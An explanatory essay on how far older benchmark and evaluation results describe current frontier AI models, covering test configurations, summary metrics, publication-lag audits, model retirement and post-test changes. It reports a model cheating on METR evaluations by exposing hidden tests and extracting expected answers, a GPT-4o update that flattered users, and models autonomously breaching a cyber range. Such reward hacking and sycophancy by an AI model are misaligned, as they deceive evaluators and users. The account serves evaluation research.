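# How much weight older evaluation results and benchmark scores should carry for current frontier AI models

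## What does an evaluation result record?

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, used to compare many models. Developers publish results when they release a model, and outside organisations run their own tests. Researchers, companies and governments rely on both to judge what AI can do and how far to trust it. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date.

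Frontier models change fast, and people go on quoting results long after the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own coding agents, estimates their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours at 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October. Someone who quoted the March figure in November would have reported OpenAI's result correctly but understated the success rate of the agents it was using by then by half.

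The weight an older result should carry depends on what has changed since the test, which is hard to judge without knowing what goes into a result.

### One evaluation, step by step

A tester first chooses an exact version of a model, because a developer may offer several versions under one product name, such as "GPT-5", and swap them later. A careful tester uses a snapshot, which is a version whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) the developer has frozen and labelled, usually with a date. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists one model it tested as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium. This is the 7 August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini, run at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The test version is dated too, and this model scored 19% on the 28 February 2025 private version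 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The next component is the harness, the software around the model during the test, which includes prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. The harness can be simple for a question-and-answer test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI asks the model to reason before it answers and shows it no worked examples. Epoch AI also leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation) empty and keeps the developer's default temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

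A test in which the model writes and runs code over many steps needs much more setup. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the process. The testers first try the model on a small development set of tasks. They use this set to choose a harness and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Some of the candidate harnesses are general-purpose, and others, such as Claude Code and Codex, are made by the model developers. The testers move to a separate, larger test set only after these steps.

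METR runs each task six times, since a model may solve a problem once and fail it on the next attempt. That makes about 1,000 runs, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). In theory this takes a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks in practice because the infrastructure breaks and tasks turn out to need repair. The procedure has also changed over the years. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight runs per task for METR's earlier measurements, with a harness that METR modified slightly for two of the models.

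Scoring often involves choices that affect the result. Epoch AI gives no marks on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, so the older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. METR has the opposite problem, because models sometimes earn marks without doing the task. Software and human reviewers search the runs for such cases and re-score them.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it in July 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could manage depended heavily on how these attempts were detected and counted, so the same runs could support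 quite different estimates.

Last, the tester reports a number with its uncertainty. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. The score published at the model's release was 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. The ten-point gap can be more than three times the stated uncertainty because this kind of error bar covers only chance variation within one set-up, not differences between reasonable set-ups.

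*Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, concludes that testers evaluate a configuration: a model release plus its instructions, settings, tools, data sources and scoring method, on a particular date. That seems right, and the model name alone identifies rather little of that configuration.

### From a dated observation to a present-tense claim

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses two sentences to show how a result can be overgeneralized. One states that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, "queried in September 2024, achieved 68%". The other states that "Large language models achieve 68%", which omits the date and attributes one model's score to the whole class of systems trained on text to produce text.

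The sentence about GPT-4o describes a past event, so if the tester did the work properly, no later release can make it false, whereas the sentence about language models describes a population that keeps changing. The first can turn into the second through a few omissions: an abstract leaves out the version, a news story leaves out the model, and a slide leaves out the month. The general sentence was poorly supported even in September 2024, since a test of one model is thin evidence about all of them, and each new release is another chance for it to be wrong.

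Iacono gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software faults. OpenAI published scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. "AI can fix about a third of these faults" was a fair summary of GPT-4o's score but a poor description of GPT-5. Iacono notes that prompts, tools and harnesses differed between the two tests, so better models may not account for the whole 41.7-point difference.

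His remedy, which he calls dated grammar, is to write that a given snapshot achieved a given score when run on a given date in a given configuration. This wording avoids implying that the score applies to today's models, though it doesn't tell readers what those models would score.

### Three kinds of distance

"Old" can mean several things here, and Iacono separates three.

**Calendar distance** is measured in days. Iacono counts from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's publication, a median of 281 days in the 40 studies he audited. Anyone reading the study later has to add the time since publication. Iacono argues that no standard penalty follows from the number of days, because a successor model may barely change the score on one task and cross a practically important threshold on another.

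**Generational distance** is the number and size of the successor releases since the test. Two models that are each 200 days old can be very different numbers of releases behind the newest models in their families. Releases also cluster in time. Between 30 June and 16 July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer of Kimi all released or announced new models. A small increase in version number does not reliably mean a small change. OpenAI reported gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 that ranged from 5.8 points on one benchmark to 15.1 on another.

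**System distance** covers everything around the model: reasoning effort, search, tools, memory, harness, the model that grades the answers, and routing. Routing means passing some requests to a different model from the one the user chose. For example, Anthropic said that requests to Claude Fable 5 that set off a safeguard could go to the older Opus 4.8.

Two results from the same week can differ in how the systems were configured and which tasks were scored. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113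 because the leaderboard dropped nine on which a fallback model had been used. The lead may well be real, but it applies to these two configurations, scored on slightly different sets of tasks.

Iacono acknowledges that his audit measured only calendar distance. The other two probably matter more to whether a result still holds.

### Capability and behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best work out of it. A behavioural test measures whether and how often the model does things such as refusing a request, cheating, flattering the user or following its instructions. Iacono rates both kinds of result as highly sensitive to change, but with different triggers. Accuracy scores and rankings change after a major new release or a switch of harness. Refusals, routing and tool use can also change when the developer alters a policy or the product,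 even without a new model.

Successive frontier models have mostly become more capable, so an old capability score from a sound test is usually a rough lower bound on what current frontier models can do. An old behavioural rate gives neither a lower nor an upper bound, because developers may train an unwanted behaviour out of one model, and the next model may show it again or show a new one.

In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, METR was trying to measure a capability, but a behaviour, cheating, made the measurement hard to interpret. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats, in addition to the model's own tendency to do so. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and may not carry over to the same model in another product.

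### Two summary measures: the time horizon and the ECI

Single scores are hard to compare across years, and two summary measures have become common in discussions of progress.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's **time horizon**, which measures a model's ability as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The time horizon of o3, then a leading OpenAI model, was around 110 minutes. The human times come mostly from skilled professionals whom METR pays to attempt the tasks without the background that a regular employee would have.

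According to METR, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works alone, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

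The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the horizon measures benchmark performance, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research work. METR concedes much of this, saying on its own page that the tasks are cleaner than real labour and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam and METR disagree mainly about what readers can extrapolate from the horizon.

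A time horizon also depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. When METR moved to a larger set in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old set (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available and some would have needed significant changes to the harness, so the old number is the only one such models will have. The larger set soon became inadequate too, and METR began marking readings above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update that November. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

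The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) puts models on one general scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's overview). A model rates higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. The index exists because a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the top scores become too close together to separate the best models. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. A model's value can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models.

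A single number for general ability makes sense because benchmark scores are highly correlated (Epoch AI, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*), but it hides differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 167 in software engineering despite a lower overall score. A high rank also doesn't show that a model can do a job competently. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

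### How an old result can mislead

The current model is different from the one that was tested, so an old capability score is usually too low to reflect what the current model can do.

Another is that the test was flawed from the start, because its questions or scoring were faulty or the answers had leaked into the training data. Epoch AI warns that MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, may overlap with mathematical material on which developers have trained many models. A leak inflates a score as much on the day of publication as two years later. Faulty questions can make a score too high or too low.

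The test conditions may also have differed, with other tools, another reasoning setting or a different harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% under one set of conditions and 65% under another, a gap that age doesn't explain. Here too, the score can be too high or too low.

A single score can have several of these problems at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so a flat discount for age works badly. Iacono would instead ask which part of a conclusion depends on the tested system being close to the current one. On his account, a 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead if the tester used a routed product or didn't report the harness.

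## How far behind the frontier is a typical published result?

Three audits from 2026, covering different fields and using different measures, found that the models in a typical published study are well behind the newest ones.

### The gap in capability

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest of the three. It searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. It kept the 18,574 papers that reported a number from testing at least one named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for most of the reading. The model extracted the models tested, their settings and the conclusions from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people independently coded a sample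 as a check.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the ECI score of the highest-rated model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. Across the 12,668 papers where this was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one price tier apart, differ by 7.9 points.

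The weak point of the headline figure is the test date, which only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure.

Researchers who record the test date may also take more care to test a recent model, in which case 10.45 could be about right for everyone else. The assumed dates may also be too late. If researchers ran their tests long before the 180-day mark, their models should be compared with an earlier, lower frontier, which makes the gap smaller. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, wrong dates could explain the whole difference only if a typical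 test took place about a year before publication. That seems long for a literature with so many preprints, so both explanations are probably partly right.

A reader on publication day wants to know how far the tested model is from the best model of that day, and that distance doesn't depend on when the test took place. Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the frontier with the average model in each month's new papers, and found a gap of 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 in April 2026. They put one major model generation at about 12 points, an average over four pairs such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. By that measure, the average paper of April 2026 was nearly two generations behind the frontier when it appeared.

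Some of the gap comes from vague model names. Where authors wrote only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor's main rule was to count it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. When they chose the version by the paper's date instead, the median gap fell to 9.01. Under the main rule, GPT-3.5 or something older was the best model in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 named such a model explicitly.

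Researchers' choice of model also contributes to the gap, along with slow publishing. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available when the researchers ran their tests, and the developer had released it within 90 days of the one they used. A study that tests GPT-4o mini while GPT-4o is available starts out behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor did not examine why researchers chose the models they did, though cost is an obvious candidate.

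The lag would do less harm if papers drew conclusions only about the models they tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and that share has risen over the years. Few papers gave readers the information needed to correct for this. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the hypothesis that negative findings about AI come mostly from the weakest models, but their test did not confirm it. So a reader can't assume that a sceptical paper is more out of date than an enthusiastic one.

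Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers. A sample of the missed papers looked slightly further behind the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

### The lag in medicine

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. For the 5,775 with a usable model name in the title or abstract, they counted the quarters between the release of the newest model family named there and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

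Part of that rise occurs because a model family with no further releases gets one quarter older every quarter, even if researchers' habits stay the same. If researchers had kept using their 2023 mix of models, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Their move to newer models offset only 56% of that increase.

The audits by Gringras and Salahshoor and by Bin Tareaf and colleagues use different units but roughly agree. At 14 ECI points a year, the eighteen-month lag that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found is about 21 points, close to the 22.46 that Gringras and Salahshoor found for April 2026. The match is partly luck, because many of the models tested were not at the frontier even on release. About a third of the papers in *Frontier Lag* are also medical, so the two samples probably overlap.

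Randomised trials, the strongest kind of study, used the oldest models. In these trials, researchers assign people by chance to groups, such as doctors working with and without a model, and compare the outcomes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found only 84 such trials. The median trial used a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag further behind the frontier because of the choice of model, not because they take one to two years from design to publication. They found that 62% of trials used a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Much of the difference came from GPT-3.5 and models identified only as "ChatGPT". Among studies of model families still under development, trials lagged no more than other designs.

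The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Only 22 trials used a model family still under development. The dating method also seems to understate the lag. Studies of GPT-4 show a median lag of one quarter, which makes sense only if lag is measured from the family's latest release rather than its first, in March 2023. A trial that used the original GPT-4 and took two years to appear could then look nearly current, and 11 of the 22 trials name GPT-4. Half of all the trials with a datable model give no version, so nobody can check which release they used.

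Calling a model "discontinued" is also a judgment made in hindsight. GPT-3.5 was a reasonable choice for a trial that began in early 2023, and if the developer dropped it before the results came out, the delay made the findings outdated. The choice of model clearly accounts for some of the lag, but it is still unclear how much of the rest comes from slow research.

### What 281 days amounts to

Iacono's audit is far smaller, covering 40 studies that he picked by hand to span a wide range of tasks and publication routes. He used no fixed search, and no second person checked the coding, so his median of 281 days describes only those 40 studies.

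The studies in his sample vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. One article appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. A recent posting date doesn't guarantee recent models either. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

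Two rates of progress can be used to convert 281 days into a rough distance from the frontier. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains about 11 points in that time (281 ÷ 365 × 14), just under one major generation by Gringras and Salahshoor's reckoning. If the time horizon doubles every four months, in line with several estimates from 2026, it doubles about 2.3 times in 281 days, which is roughly a fivefold increase (2^2.3 ≈ 5). The best models would then manage tasks about five times as long as those the frontier managed when the tested model came out.

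| Age of the newest model | Example | Rise in the frontier, in ECI points | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | Iacono's median preprint | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 281 days | Iacono's median study | 11 | 5 times |
| 395 days | Iacono's median journal article | 15 | 9.5 times |
| 646 days | the median study, read a year after publication | 25 | 40 times |

The horizon column depends heavily on the doubling time, which researchers dispute. With METR's long-run figure of seven months, from 2025, the factor for 281 days drops from 5 to 2.5. The fortyfold growth in the last row comes from compounding the assumed doubling time and is not a measurement. Both columns also assume the tested model was at the frontier when it was released. If it was a cheaper model from the same family as a frontier model, the real distance is larger.

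These rates are averages for the best models over broad sets of tasks. Performance on a single task can improve much faster than the average, or not at all. Once a model gets every question right, later models can't improve on its score. A task can also be so hard that successive generations of models fail it. All six models in Hong's test of real work fell short, whatever their ECI scores.

### The Zero Energy range

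The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI also found that the model could not finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

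AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out on 1 December, less than eight months later. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design.

In the task described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It is told to obtain the password hash of an administrator account in the research part of the network, and is given no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can reuse.

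AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, more slowly and at $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but models still improved faster than it predicted, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports.

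OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. At the average rates of improvement, two months add about 2 ECI points and make the time horizon 1.4 times as long. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with Sol to 100% with Astra. Long pass-or-fail tasks are prone to jumps like this because a model gets no credit until it can complete every step. A correct report in August that Sol could not take over the range would have stopped describing the frontier within weeks.

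The range was easier than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access. If so, the error makes the attack less impressive but doesn't explain why one model failed and the others succeeded.

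OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, no human security team was watching, and the simulated company was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI expects that a better harness or a larger budget would improve the results, which it calls a floor.

In advice published alongside the result, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date and to review it, according to Help Net Security. Engadget words this more strongly, describing such analyses as outdated. The softer wording fits better with the rest of what Haigh wrote, including his warning that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

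A calendar-year cut-off is crude, but it makes sense as a trigger for a review, which usually takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong assumption about attackers could do. The cut-off is lenient for evidence about what models can do, since a risk analysis from July 2026 that relied on the failures of that month's best models would also need another look. Other parts of the same document, such as the list of the organisation's machines exposed to the internet, may still be sound. Haigh acknowledged that his practical advice on patching, passkeys and backups was not new.

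### What older studies still offer

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the main objection to audits like theirs: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any study with a newer model, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. A large ECI gap is a reason to recheck a finding, but the finding may still hold.

The frontier isn't always the right comparison. A hospital that uses a cheap model needs evidence about that model, even if a better one exists at many times the price. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis against the best model within ten times the price of the cheapest, but they lacked the historical prices. Their published gap is therefore measured against the best model available at any price. That is the right comparison for a claim about what AI can do, but it may not be for a claim about what a clinic should buy.

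The slow studies are often the most rigorous. In the medical sample, preprints had the newest models, but only 2.5% of all records came from randomised, controlled or prospective studies, and none of those were from preprint servers. Trials take longer than tests on examination questions, but they can show whether doctors make better decisions when they use a model. Excluding every study with a model more than a year old would keep most of the preprints but remove more than half of the trials whose model can be dated.

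Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either commit to the newest available model when they register a trial and then adapt, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced. Under either approach, if the model changes halfway through, early and late participants receive different treatments, and the result becomes harder to attribute to either model. When a study needs no new participants, rerunning part of it with a successor model after it is finished would be simpler, but only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly included such an update.

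### Retired models

Rerunning an evaluation on a new model is most informative when the old model is still available to test too. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a changed score comes from the new model or from a small difference in the set-up. But developers usually withdraw old models within a few years of release. When METR changed its set of tasks, it couldn't test some older models on the new set because they had been withdrawn.

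Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that appear most often in biomedical abstracts. They counted 8,931 mentions across 5,242 papers. In about 42% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model by publication or planned to retire it within the following two years. In only 2.9% was the model already retired at publication, so others can repeat most studies for some period after they appear. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

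Developers can retire a popular model before papers that cite it are published. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that cite it appeared after its retirement. OpenAI set GPT-5's retirement for December 2026, 16 months after its release.

The 42% is approximate because Wolfrath and colleagues worked from abstracts, developers can move retirement dates, and the paper gives two different figures for the number of abstracts searched. The true share of studies that nobody will be able to repeat is probably higher. The count leaves out papers that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which readers cannot trace to any one model. It also treats GPT-4o, which has more than 1,300 mentions, as having no retirement date, though it will probably get one.

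A study may be impossible to repeat, even while the model is still available, if the paper doesn't say exactly which build it tested. Only seven of the 40 studies Iacono examined did so. Reporting is better in leading medical journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier review of 159 papers in those journals, 50.9% of which gave the date of the query, compared with 18.4% in their own broader sample.

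Open-weight models avoid the retirement problem, because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same model years later. They made up only 12% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues counted. The usual reason to avoid them is that they trail the best closed models. Haigh, citing AISI, puts that delay at four to six months, or about 5 to 7 ECI points at the current pace. If the estimate holds outside cybersecurity, a researcher who picked the newest open-weight model would be closer to the frontier than the median paper in *Frontier Lag*, which trails by 10.45 points, but further away than the median paper with a stated test date.

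## Is the model in use the one that was tested?

Customers may be using a different system from the one that was tested, even when the result is only weeks old and the model is still on sale. Developers keep a product name for months or years while they retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, adjust its safety filters and move it to other hardware. They intend most of these changes as improvements, and they seldom publish a full set of new scores with each one.

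### Labels that move

Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. Google's "latest" labels always refer to its newest release, as tairc points out, and Anthropic has older convenience names alongside its fixed, dated ones. A company that builds software on a "latest" label gets the new model without changing its code.

People who use a chat app usually can't choose which snapshot of a model they get. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024, all under the same name. Each involved new post-training, in which developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and shape its answers with examples and rewards.

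OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this sycophancy.

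OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout that week therefore used two versions of the model, one of them under two different system prompts. Results from a sycophancy test of the earlier version would have stopped applying to ChatGPT on Friday and applied again from the following Tuesday.

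OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. Retesting after every update would have helped only if the new tests had covered the behaviour that changed.

### Training and adjustment after the test

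Outside testers often work on a checkpoint, a version saved during training, while the developer continues to work on the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected details of what testers received for models released in 2025. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates. AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's testers had a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. xAI said it released the version that went through the final round of tests, but it didn't name the testers, so outsiders can't easily confirm this.

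Sometimes the tested model is never released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case of a model changing between testing and release. SecureBio, which independently evaluates biological risks from AI, received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

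SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards. The safeguards work at the model level, where the model itself declines a request, and at the system level, where separate programs called classifiers screen for dangerous content and block it. One variant had the biological classifiers off, another had no safeguards at either level, and others had the full safeguards planned for the public product.

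One of SecureBio's benchmarks consists of requests that could assist serious biological misuse. The early variant with its classifiers off refused 2.1% of them. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them with classifiers off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100% with the classifiers still off. In the variants with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout the assessment.

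Knowledge scores hardly changed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, the GPT-6.2 Astra variants all scored between about 59% and 62%, far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores. By late November, the October findings were still about right on knowledge but almost completely wrong on the refusal rate without classifiers.

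Ordinary users would never have encountered the low refusal rate, because the classifiers blocked what the model failed to refuse. The rate still matters to SecureBio because people can get past classifiers with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safeguards), and because OpenAI can turn classifiers off for approved customers. Those are good reasons to want both refusals and classifiers, although approved customers are presumably less likely to misuse the model.

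The October finding went out of date because OpenAI acted on it. A bad safety result before release gives a developer a reason to change the model, while a good one doesn't, so published pre-release failures will tend to make a model look less safe than the released version is. The retest's perfect score is weaker evidence about similar requests that SecureBio hadn't shown OpenAI, because OpenAI knew which benchmark had exposed the problem. OpenAI's system card describes a wider adjustment. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's statement that the company changed the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after jailbreak resistance had regressed.

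### One set of weights with several refusal rates

Refusals can also differ between products available at the same time. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only which requests the model answers and who may use it.

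Refusals, rather than a difference in knowledge, seem to account for the whole 15-point gap between GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, and GPT-6 Astra on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. Rosalind answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and Astra 63.3%, with refusals counted as wrong. Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model didn't refuse gives about 86% for Rosalind and 89% for Astra. The division is rough because OpenAI scored the most frequent of 32 answers to each question.

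GPT-6 Astra can behave differently for different users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model so that its refusal boundary can be made stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group. It also sells Astra for Law, a configuration for lawyers that scores higher on a legal benchmark than the standard model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A published refusal rate is therefore hard to use unless the tester states what kind of account it came from.

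*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should test models both before and after applying safeguards. Most developers then reported only one of the two. In the paper's case study, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests the researchers derived from the same questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

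Developers have long since replaced those models, but the argument still holds. A test without safeguards estimates what someone who defeats them could obtain, while a test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user gets. If a developer later changes just the filters, only the test with safeguards needs repeating.

### The Llama 4 that Meta ranked and the one it released

Even on release day, the released model can differ from the one that was tested. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard on which people compare two answers and vote for the better one. That score put Llama 4 Maverick in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported the ranking, then added a correction because Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental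 chat version", which was not the Maverick that people could download.

Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's response that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, though a single post is weak evidence for the exact rank.

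Chatbot Arena made this easy for Meta. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, developers could test several private variants at once without having to release or identify them, and Meta did so just before Llama 4 came out. Private testing inflates scores even when nobody tunes a model to please voters. If a developer enters ten variants of equal quality and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The released model won't perform any better because of this luck, even if it is exactly the variant that won.

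### Prompts, routing and compressed weights

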